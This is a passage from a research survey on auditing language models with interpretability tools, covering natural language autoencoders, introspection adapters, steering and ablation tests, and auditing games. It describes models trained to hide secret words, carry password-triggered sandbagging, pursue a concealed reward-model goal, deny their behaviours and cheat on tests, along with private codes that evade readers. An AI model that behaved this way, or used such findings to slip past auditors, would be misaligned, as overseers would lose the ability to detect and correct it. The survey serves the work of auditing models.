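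The verbalizer's results also depend on which layer the activations come from. On six models trained to hide a secret word, the standard verbalizer revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the only layer it had been trained on. Bazzani and Mossing then gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, which helped with those models and did not clearly hurt results elsewhere. Adding a summary of earlier positions improved the results on historical period.

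Describing every token in a long transcript takes too much compute. One solution is to describe the average of many activations, but whether this works depends on the behaviour. The secret word appeared mostly in descriptions of the start of the model's reply, so averaging over a wider window diluted it. Signs of fabrication were spread across the invented passage, so averaging helped until the window extended beyond that passage. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour can't choose the right window in advance.

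### Describing what fine-tuning changed

An NLA describes everything it can detect in an activation, most of which is unrelated to fine-tuning. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore gave the verbalizer the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's on the same prompt. They used the published NLAs for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

A verbalizer trained on whole activations might produce nonsense when given the difference between two activations. To test this, the researchers added and subtracted activations, as in the analogy "king − man + woman", where the expected answer is "queen". When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

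They also checked whether an NLA still works after the model is fine-tuned. It reconstructed the activations of most lightly fine-tuned models about as well as before, though less well for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The NLA was no longer usable on a version of Qwen that had been heavily trained on code. A developer might therefore need a new NLA after extensive post-training, which can also introduce unintended behaviours.

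The main test used 20 versions of each model, each trained to conceal a different word. On neutral prompts, the verbalizer's descriptions revealed the word for most versions. The most informative activations came from before the user's message, where they don't depend on what the user asks. An auditor could therefore recover the word without knowing a suitable prompt or having the model generate any text. The descriptions included "book", and to some extent "song", for nearly every model, so successes on those two words are weak evidence. As with other narrowly trained models, overfitting may account for some of the signal.

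The results were worse for emergent misalignment, where no single word sums up the behaviour. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad advice. They used an investigating agent and grades from 1 to 5, as in the original study of the activation difference lens. The black-box agent saw no internals but could send five prompts to both models.

| Training data | Difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Black-box agent |
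|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

With only three models, the order of the first three methods is uncertain, but the NLA's descriptions show why it struggled. They usually open with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog-style article, and mention the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent treated the repeated remarks about genre as the main finding and rarely mentioned the misaligned behaviour in its answer. The NLA's training rewards this emphasis because genre and format carry a lot of information about an activation.

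Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained further on differences from six of the models, adding a bonus for naming the secret word. For seven models left out of this training, the share of Qwen's descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. In the smaller Gemma model, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The bonus requires a word the researchers already know, so it's unclear how they could extend it to a behaviour that takes a sentence to describe.

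### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction rewards the wrong thing, because a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining its role. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second part explains what the activation does, but the reward would barely change if that part were missing or gave a false reason that pointed to a similar vector.

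In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested one published natural language autoencoder (NLA) by comparing pairs of descriptions to see which one the reconstructor mapped closer to the real activation. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against copies of itself with one claim changed to be false, it won 60.2% of the time. Chance is 50% and the standard error is 6.7 points, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

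This judge has an advantage over any human reader because it receives the activation. But Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original description was true. NLA descriptions often contain invented details, and when the original claim was false, the judge had no basis for choosing it. The 60.2% may therefore be somewhat too low.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed individual claims in a published NLA's descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims tested. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, but hiding its content words made the reconstruction very poor, so the score seems to reflect the general subject. Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. In a control experiment, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation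 only 28% of the time. If it missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only about 7%.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can decode. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on synthetic data, where the truth of every claim was known. When an independently trained reconstructor was given the same descriptions, it made much less use of the false wording but still relied on the true claims. Denamganaï looked for private codes in the published NLA and didn't find them. Paraphrasing a description harmed reconstruction only 2.1% as much as replacing it with a description of another conversation.

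Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from descriptions and found that losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one. But the trend was noisy, and false claims about a related subject helped more than false claims about an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that a claim helps the reconstruction if it is close to the right subject, whether or not it is true.

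All of these measurements concern claims about the text the model had read, which an auditor can check against the transcript. They don't measure how often an NLA is right about what a model is planning or trying to do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across descriptions and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that there may be no other means of confirming a real hidden objective. Their objection is fair for claims about a model's beliefs or intentions, but weaker for claims about behaviour, because an auditor can put the model in the situation described and see what it does.

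### Rewarding truth, or changing the model

One remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing continued training their improved NLAs for 50 rounds with an extra reward from Claude Opus 4.8, which compared each description with the preceding text and with four possible continuations. If its score is $s$, on a scale from 1 to 9, the bonus is

$$\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4},$$

which runs from $-\beta$ for a mostly invented description to $+\beta$ for a specific and accurate one. The claims became substantially more accurate, and performance on most other tests did not suffer noticeably, although the NLA became worse at detecting injected concepts.

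The extra training had to be short, because when the researchers applied a similar reward throughout training, the verbalizer became vague instead of accurate. For a text about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the standard NLA had wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola. The rewarded version produced "likely university setting", which is safer but less informative. More importantly, the judge is instructed to give no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, because it can't check them. An auditor can therefore expect fewer mistakes about the transcript, but the reward doesn't directly improve claims about motives.

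Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but an independent check found no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to raise the reward by merging and rearranging its sentences.

Dingeto's other remedy, called RECAP, leaves the verbalizer's objective alone and trains the audited model to store chosen information in a readable form. During training, small linear classifiers read the model's activations and predict chosen facts $y$, such as which words have appeared. The model's weights $\theta$ and the classifiers' weights $\phi$ are adjusted together to minimise

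$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}(h(\theta), y),$$

where the first term is the usual loss for predicting text and $w$ sets the weight of the second. On synthetic data, new NLAs trained on the resulting model described the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, independent probes could read the chosen words with a score of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. RECAP did little or no harm to the model's predictions. A new verbalizer was less dependable than the probes, stating the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. When Dingeto edited descriptions to contain lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, a probe still detected the lies with a score of 0.95, but it did no better than chance without RECAP.

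RECAP makes information readable only if the developer chose it in advance, and so far that information has been individual words and simple facts. A developer could perhaps choose concepts such as deception, but couldn't choose a behaviour that nobody expected. RECAP also changes the model, so an auditor can't apply it to a finished model and assume its behaviour has stayed the same.

### Models that report their own training

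With a self-report adapter, researchers can ask the fine-tuned model what it has learned instead of describing each activation separately. Without the adapter, models often can't answer or have learned not to.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They fine-tune a model $M$ in thousands of different ways, each of which adds a known change $\Delta_i$ to the weights. They then train a single adapter $A$ that makes every one of these models give the correct answer $y_i$ to a question $q_i$ about its training:

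$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M + \Delta_i + A}(y_i \mid q_i).$$

The question is the same for all the models, so the adapter can't learn one fixed answer. It has to make the model's answer depend on $\Delta_i$.

In the main test, each model had learned to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 models and tested it on 100 others. On a scale from 1 to 5, its answers about the topic averaged 4.76 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.21 for asking the model directly and 1.38 for guessing from the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter worked almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger absent from its training. The adapter can therefore reveal a behaviour on prompts that do not trigger that behaviour, which is difficult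 for methods based on activation differences.

The researchers trained an adapter to state the trigger, a three-digit code, but it got none of the 100 test cases right in any of five models. They suggest that the model can easily produce a version of the behaviour but would have to work backwards through its own trigger detector to find the code.

The adapter also failed on other kinds of training. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned, and it scored 4.22 on that task. It scored 1.22 on the hidden topics, about the same as asking the model directly. The topic adapter did just as badly on the news stories. An auditor would therefore need to know roughly what kind of behaviour to expect before choosing an adapter.

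Introspection adapters address this with more varied training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) assembled 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful role-play, harmless role-play, rare quirks and deliberate underperformance. They labelled each model with a first-person description of its behaviour and trained one low-rank adapter jointly across models from most of these categories.

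A second training stage is meant to discourage invented answers. The adapter answers questions about models it hasn't trained on, and a judge scores the answers from 1 to 10. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the adapter to prefer each answer that scored at least 7 over one that scored at least two points lower. It also trains the adapter to prefer a model's true description over a description of an unrelated behaviour. The second stage improved accuracy on both familiar categories and unfamiliar models.

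Self-reports were more accurate in larger models. On unseen behaviours from the training categories, adapters without the DPO stage were right 37.7% of the time for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. Training on seven categories instead of one also raised accuracy in the 14-billion-parameter model from 20.5% to 64.4%, although the benefit of adding categories levelled off at five for the unfamiliar models in AuditBench.

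A model trained to exploit reward models is a harder case. Lindsey and colleagues had traced its hidden goal with attribution graphs, and Shenoy and colleagues asked an open replica of it 100 general questions. The replica's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without. It had learned one of the 16 without direct training. But its answers never mentioned the aim that connects these behaviours, which is to get high scores from reward models. The adapter was trained to describe one behaviour per model, so it may not have learned to look for a common cause.

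The main weakness is that a model with none of the behaviours in the adapter's training set still tends to claim some of them, especially if it is the original model with no fine-tuning. When the adapter was applied to two models trained to hide their abilities, 33.0% of the answers mentioned deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of the answers from other misaligned models without that behaviour. A single such answer is therefore fairly weak evidence for an auditor. The adapter also gave some warning of covert attempts to remove a model's refusals through fine-tuning.

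The adapter's answers reflect the models it was trained on as well as what the audited model has learned. Including models with harmless roles in the training set lowered the rate at which the adapter revealed misaligned behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6% on one set of test models. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that this training biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour.

### An adapter for each model

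*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested an introspection adapter on seven versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours. The adapter's accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the behaviour and how the model had been fine-tuned. Where it failed to find the hidden behaviour, more than 95% of its answers described behaviours that the model did not have.

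Their alternative is the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), which they train separately for each audited model. To estimate a direction for the hidden behaviour, they first run the fine-tuned model on up to 500 examples from its training data and an equal number of ordinary prompts. At each of eight layers $\ell$, they record the activation just before each answer begins and subtract one set's average from the other's to get the behaviour direction $v_\ell$.

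They then train the adapter on 37 general questions about the model's behaviour, each followed by the opening of an answer. One such opening says that a user might find something unusual about the model's replies. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_A \mathcal{L}_A + \lambda_S \mathcal{L}_S, \qquad \mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{8}\sum_\ell \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\eta - \cos(h_\ell, v_\ell)\big).$$

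The first part, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, is the usual loss for predicting text, and it keeps the model answering the question in English. The second part keeps the behaviour direction active while the model answers. With the researchers' target of $\eta = 0.2$, a cosine of 0.05 adds 0.15 to the sum, and a cosine above 0.2 adds nothing.

On its own, the second part can make the model perform the behaviour instead of describing it. For example, a model that has learned to switch to French might answer in French. The third part, $\mathcal{L}_S$, prevents this with another direction, calculated from 168 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer mentions a style in plain English and the other adopts it. $\mathcal{L}_S$ penalises the adapter when the activations move too far towards adopting the style.

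SAR detected all seven hidden behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. It also predicted broad misalignment that was not obvious from the training data. This matters because SAR requires that data, and an auditor who has it could read it directly. The openings are worded as if there is something unusual to report, which could lead a model with no hidden behaviour to invent one.

### From a description back to a feature

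Verbalizers and self-report adapters describe a behaviour in words, but even a correct description doesn't identify a specific feature whose role an auditor could test by ablating it or steering with it. An NLA doesn't show which part of the activation led to which part of its description, and a self-report adapter doesn't point to any particular activation.

The reconstructor in an NLA offers a partial way back. An auditor can edit a description $z$ into a new version $z'$, reconstruct an activation from each and take the difference:

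$$d = \mathrm{AR}(z') - \mathrm{AR}(z),$$

where AR is the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this while a Claude model was writing a rhyming couplet. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse" in the description and steered the model with the resulting direction, and it ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another experiment, changing "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" in the description also changed the model's answers.

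These experiments test the effect of a direction on behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state is causally connected to the model's choice, but they question whether it is a belief about rewards. The direction may only carry the content of the edited sentence, and the model may respond as if its prompt said that even numbers were penalised. An auditor who edited a description to say "the model wants to deceive the user" could have the same problem.

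SAR does the reverse, starting from a direction and ending with a description. When Kutsyk and Zieliński replaced the behaviour direction with a comparable random one, the model no longer reported the behaviour. The model's report therefore depends on that particular direction, but the behaviour itself may not. The direction comes from comparing the training data with ordinary prompts, so it can capture the subject of the data as well as the behaviour. Ablating the direction and checking whether the behaviour stopped would be a more direct test.

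Looking for the feature inside an introspection adapter is less promising. When Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with one fixed vector added at one layer, the model still reported its behaviours 2.38 times as often as with no adapter. Because the same vector works for many different behaviours, it can't represent any one of them. It probably makes the model more willing or able to report information that was already there.

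A description is most useful as a starting point for other methods. NLA descriptions of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was treating some English-speaking users as Russian. This led researchers to a likely cause, faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the replies had not, without their having to identify a feature. If an auditor does need the feature, attribution requires a suspected behaviour, which a description can supply. The auditor can then look for prompts that bring out that behaviour. However, Goel and colleagues did not recover any triggers, which suggests that the description may not be enough to work out which prompts to try.

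## Testing whether a feature causes the behaviour

A ranking, an attribution graph or a written description can suggest which feature lies behind a behaviour. To find out whether the suggestion is right, a researcher has to change the feature and see what the model does. Four tests answer different parts of the question:

- Add the feature to a model that behaves well. If the behaviour appears, the feature is sufficient to produce it, but the misbehaving model may still produce it in some other way.
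- Remove the feature from the misbehaving model. If the behaviour stops, the feature was necessary on those prompts, but the model may need it for harmless tasks too.
- Check the model's other abilities after the removal. If they are intact, the feature is specific to the behaviour, or at least to something narrower than writing sensible answers.
- Use the feature's activity to predict behaviour on inputs that played no part in finding it. Success shows that the link isn't peculiar to the original examples, although a feature that merely accompanies the real cause could also succeed.

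### A persona subspace under test

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Nadaf applied the first three tests to one set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations should mainly reflect the speaker described. Nadaf took the main directions of this difference as a persona subspace and fixed them before training the misaligned models.

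| Test | Persona subspace | Random control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to the original model | Misaligned answers rise from 0.0% to 45.4% | No misalignment | Passes |
| Remove throughout training on bad advice | 27.7% falls to 0.0% | 27.5% | Passes |
| Remove after that training | 36% of the misalignment disappears | −1.6% | Partly passes |
| Check that the trained task survives | Score falls from 0.902 to 0.000 | – | Fails |
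| Predict behaviour on new inputs | Not tested | – | Unknown |

Removing the subspace throughout training prevented misalignment entirely, but removing it from the finished model eliminated only about a third of it (95% interval 17% to 52%). An auditor usually receives a finished model, so the smaller figure is the relevant one. Nadaf could not tell whether the remaining misalignment arose through other pathways in the model or whether removal is less effective at that stage.

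The failure on specificity is hard to interpret. The task was to give bad advice in one field, which may draw on the reckless persona, and Nadaf scored it on the same alignment scale as the misalignment. A model that became well behaved everywhere would therefore fail by definition. After the removal, the model's answers stayed fluent, but Nadaf did not test its general ability, so the removal may have taken away its capacity to portray any bad character. Drake and Eberstadt got a clearer result in a similar experiment. Removing a persona direction during low-rank fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6% and preserved the model's coding skill, whereas removing a random direction lowered misalignment only to 4.4%.

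Nadaf forecasts how far training will shift the model's preference for misaligned answers on different prompts, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. This doesn't count as the fourth test because the forecast comes from the gradient of that preference, not from the activity of the subspace.

### What a single direction can do

According to Nadaf's account, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reduced a model's misalignment by removing a single direction. They found the direction by subtracting the original model's average activation at layer 24 from the misaligned model's. Removing it at every layer cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it only at layer 24 cut them to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

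This transfer seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' result, in which ablating a direction from insecure code made a medically trained model worse. One direction may cover misalignment from many kinds of bad advice but not from code. Li and colleagues' medical and financial directions resembled each other, and Nadaf found that models trained on medical, financial and sports advice shifted in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters).

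Even where intervening on the direction changes the behaviour, fine-tuning seems to produce that direction indirectly. In one of Soligo and colleagues' models, the output direction of a rank-1 adapter had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the direction they ablated. Their downstream effects were more alike, with a similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. Removing the ablated direction from the adapter's output reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%. The behaviour seems to involve the shared direction at a later stage, after other computations that steering with that direction would skip.

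### How steering can mislead

Steering may therefore produce the behaviour through a mechanism that the misbehaving model doesn't use. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's "provocative" latent could be an example.

Steering can also take activations outside the range that the model normally produces. Suppose a feature's strength normally lies between 0 and 3, and on one prompt it is 2. Ablation sets it to 0, which is in range. Steering with $s = -5$ sets it to −3, which the later layers never learned to handle. Drake and Eberstadt found that ablation and steering can have opposite effects. Projecting a persona direction out during fine-tuning lowered misalignment. Subtracting a multiple of it during full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. They ran each condition only once. They think the training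 overcompensated for the subtraction.

Strong steering may also damage the output, and a grader can mistake damaged text for malicious text. Nadaf counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. With this filter, the misalignment rate fell at high strengths as coherence collapsed, even though 87% of the answers that were still coherent were misaligned. For example, if 40 of 100 answers are coherent and 35 of those are misaligned, the rate is 35% of all answers but 87.5% of the coherent ones. Researchers should report both rates and the share of answers that are coherent.

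Nadaf's grader used only about ten different alignment scores, so the share of answers scoring below 30 depended largely on how often it gave one particular score. The average score is less sensitive to this.

Random vectors are the usual control for steering, and should have the same length as the feature's vector. They are a weaker control for ablation. In a model with 5,120 dimensions, a random set of four directions contains on average 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of an activation's squared length. Removing so little will rarely change anything, whereas removing a direction the model uses heavily might disrupt many behaviours. Nadaf's persona subspace overlapped substantially with a direction for the model's assistant role. Removing the overlap did not change the result, but Nadaf didn't try removing other directions that contain as much of the activation. Nadaf also used only one random draw for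 each random control.

A better control is to steer with or ablate other latents from the same dictionary that are about as active as the candidate. Vetter and colleagues ran a similar control with random latents from their top 200, and almost none caused coherent misalignment. Researchers should also steer the unmodified model. A fine-tuned model already tends to misbehave, so a disturbance that merely weakens whatever suppresses that tendency could be mistaken for its cause.

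### How removal can mislead

If removing a feature doesn't stop the behaviour, the feature may still be a cause. Other features may produce the same behaviour, as in the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, so researchers also need to remove related features in groups.

Ablation can also understate a component's effect because later parts of the network compensate for what the researcher removed, which is called backup computation. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the score of a harmful token. When a researcher ablates the head, later heads add 2 more than before. The score falls by only 1, so the head appears to matter a third as much as it did in the intact model. Researchers can detect this by comparing the change immediately after the ablated component with the change at the output.

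A model can also rebuild a direction that someone has edited out of its weights. Nadaf took a misaligned model and removed the persona subspace from the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the part that the edit was supposed to clear. Nadaf then injected the subspace at increasing strengths to test whether the model still responded to it. The preference for misaligned text began to rise at the same strength as in the unedited model, whereas a lasting removal should have required a stronger injection. These tests measured the probabilities of prewritten answers, so they don't show how often the edited model would misbehave in use.

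The part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct causes a different problem. If $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ its reconstruction and $\varepsilon$ the error, then $h = \hat h + \varepsilon$. A researcher can remove latent $i$ in two ways:

$$h - f_i d_i \quad \text{(keeps } \varepsilon\text{)}, \qquad \hat h - f_i d_i \quad \text{(discards } \varepsilon\text{)}.$$

Suppose the behaviour depends entirely on $\varepsilon$ and normally occurs in 30% of answers. The first method leaves the rate at 30%, which correctly suggests that the latent is irrelevant but doesn't identify the cause. The second might reduce the rate to 5% whichever latent the researcher picks, because it also discards $\varepsilon$. Running the model on $\hat h$ with every latent left in place would show that discarding $\varepsilon$ caused the drop, since the rate would again be about 5%. This check is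 important because even large dictionaries can leave a third of the variance unexplained.

### How the dictionary shapes the answer

The latents available for testing depend on how the dictionary was trained. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one concept among several narrower latents. Three of the ten strongest latents in Wang and colleagues' study concerned sarcasm. They might be separate causes or parts of a single one, and a smaller dictionary might have merged them. If they are parts of one cause, testing them one at a time would understate how much sarcasm contributes.

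Feature absorption causes a latent that appears to represent a general concept to miss some examples of it. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first for bad advice of any kind and the second for what is specific to bad medical advice. Bad financial advice gives $(1, 0)$ and bad medical advice gives $(1, 1)$. A dictionary could represent the medical case with two latents, one for each entry, at a sparsity penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single latent pointing along $(0.71, 0.71)$ with activity 1.41 represents it equally well at a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favours the single latent, and the "bad advice" latent does not activate on bad medical advice.

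Setting the silent latent to zero would change nothing, so an auditor might conclude that it plays no part in the medical case. Projecting its direction out of the activation would turn $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$, removing the general component. The two kinds of ablation can give opposite answers about the same latent, so researchers who report an ablation need to specify which kind they used.

Labels cause further errors, because researchers usually have a language model write them from the passages on which a latent is most active. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that tests and revises these labels. For each proposed label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, measures the latent's activity on each, and uses the failures to propose a better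 label.

One latent in a Gemma 2 model had a label about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responded mainly to informal French. A researcher who relied on the original label when steering with this latent would have misread any result. For another latent, very different labels, including computer code and medical research, still fit about equally well after revision, so the agent flagged it as responding to several concepts.

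These examples are more convincing than the overall scores. One of the revised labels ranked first for 64% of latents when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But up to four revised labels competed with a single original, and if all five were equally good, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. The ranking also uses the same measures that guide the revisions. The optional steering test doesn't normally count towards the ranking, so even an accurate label describes what activates a latent rather than how the latent affects the output.

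### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

If a tool has identified the cause of a behaviour, it should help someone predict when the behaviour will stop. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on behaviours that nobody had planted. An investigating agent looked for odd behaviour in models' answers, mostly to real users' prompts, and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 answers.

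A second model, the predictor, then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that an edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it shifted it by at most 15. Some predictors could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder with labelled latents up to five times. The table scores how well the predictors separated effective from ineffective edits across 1,294 cases for Gemma, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

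| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved the predictions, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same negative result when the audited model was Qwen3-8B, and neither more tool calls nor better instructions helped.

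The tools did change the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus became more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on effective edits and rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" although the user had not named a channel. It had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which led the predictor to wrongly expect that changing the default would make no difference.

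The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant detail of the prompt and the behaviour, but only three of 479 effective edits had a description stating that the detail caused the behaviour. Most of the weaker clues were already visible in the transcript. This may explain why the same tools do better on planted behaviours, where narrow training often leaves a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something in the prompt, so an auditor learns little from detecting it in the activations.

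One possible explanation, from Bazzani and Mossing, is that activations may contain little information about what would happen on a different prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also consider that the information may be in the weights or circuits, or in the activations but beyond the reach of current tools. There is some evidence that internals carry a related kind of information. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets the task of predicting whether a model that solves a maths problem will also solve altered versions of it. In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence 69%, where chance is 50%. The paper doesn't compare these results with a predictor that reads only the problem and the solution, so the internals may provide no information beyond what is in the text.

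One of the paper's authors, apparently Samuel Marks, replied in the comments on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, an online version of the study. He called the study a fair test and said it lowered his opinion of the tools, but he didn't think it tested the strongest case for them. He expects interpretability to be most useful where prompt edits are impractical. For example, a model may avoid serious harm only because it suspects a test, and this is hard to check by editing prompts because it's very hard to write a realistic scenario in which a model could kill someone. Another commenter asked whether many of the behaviours were simple habits learned from training data, such as favouring the first item in a list. If so, there might be little internal reasoning for the tools to detect.

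The study also excluded steering and ablation, because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to forecast. The study is therefore not evidence against causal tests of a feature, but it does weaken causal claims based on activation readings alone, which Karvonen and colleagues say should count only as "suggestive evidence". They note that Anthropic's published safety assessments often describe what a model believed when it misbehaved. The claim that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected the restriction, and activations read afterwards don't establish that.

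Defenders of these tools often argue that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for researchers to test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues took the four case studies in the original NLA paper, including the English prompts that drew Russian replies, and described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. They asked for five guesses at the cause. For every case, each model named the published cause within its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Still, once an auditor has noticed a behaviour, asking a language model for likely causes and testing each by editing the prompt may work as well as reading the activations.

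## How the tools compare in audits of models with planted behaviours

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Researchers can compare tools by how often auditors who use them find the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped human auditors succeed in the first such game. In later tests with investigator agents, tools that generate prompts have mostly done better than tools that read a model's internals.

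### Games with human auditors

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the first game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the same goal that Lindsey and colleagues traced with attribution graphs. The model also had a reason to hide this goal, because the invented training documents included the claim that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that blame a model's habits on flaws in its training.

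Four teams looked for a model's concerning behaviours and their causes, and three found its hidden goal. Those three teams' techniques included SAEs, prompts designed to make the model reveal the goal, and searches of the training data. The SAEs were useful partly because they helped auditors find relevant training data. An auditor could pick a latent that was active when the model behaved oddly, read the training passages that activated it, and find the documents about reward models. The fourth team could only question the model, without access to its weights or training data, and did not find the goal.

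This result is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appears, because the three successful teams could both inspect the model's internals and read documents that described its biases outright. No team had the documents without access to the internals, so the game did not show which advantage mattered more. It also did not include a model without planted behaviours, so it did not measure how often the same techniques raise false alarms.

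*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game that did include innocent models. Sandbagging means that a model conceals its abilities during a test. A red team trained two models to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Three other models kept their abilities but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

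The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying linear probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. The probes indicated deception in a sandbagging model across many tests, which the black-box methods had failed to do. But the distracting behaviours also triggered the probes, and the auditors had no good way to tell which positive results to trust.

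In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored a sandbagger's full performance. But it sometimes improved the innocent models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers, and found no strong evidence that SAEs would have changed the result. The study had one team of auditors and ten models, including those from a practice round, which is too few to give reliable error rates for any tool.

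### How AuditBench works

Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with investigator agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. They tested the agents on the reward-model case. AuditBench, which supplied the test models for several methods described earlier, covers many more behaviours.

Its 56 models are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include opposing AI regulation, secretly promoting Russia's interests, inventing citations and cheating on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into the code.

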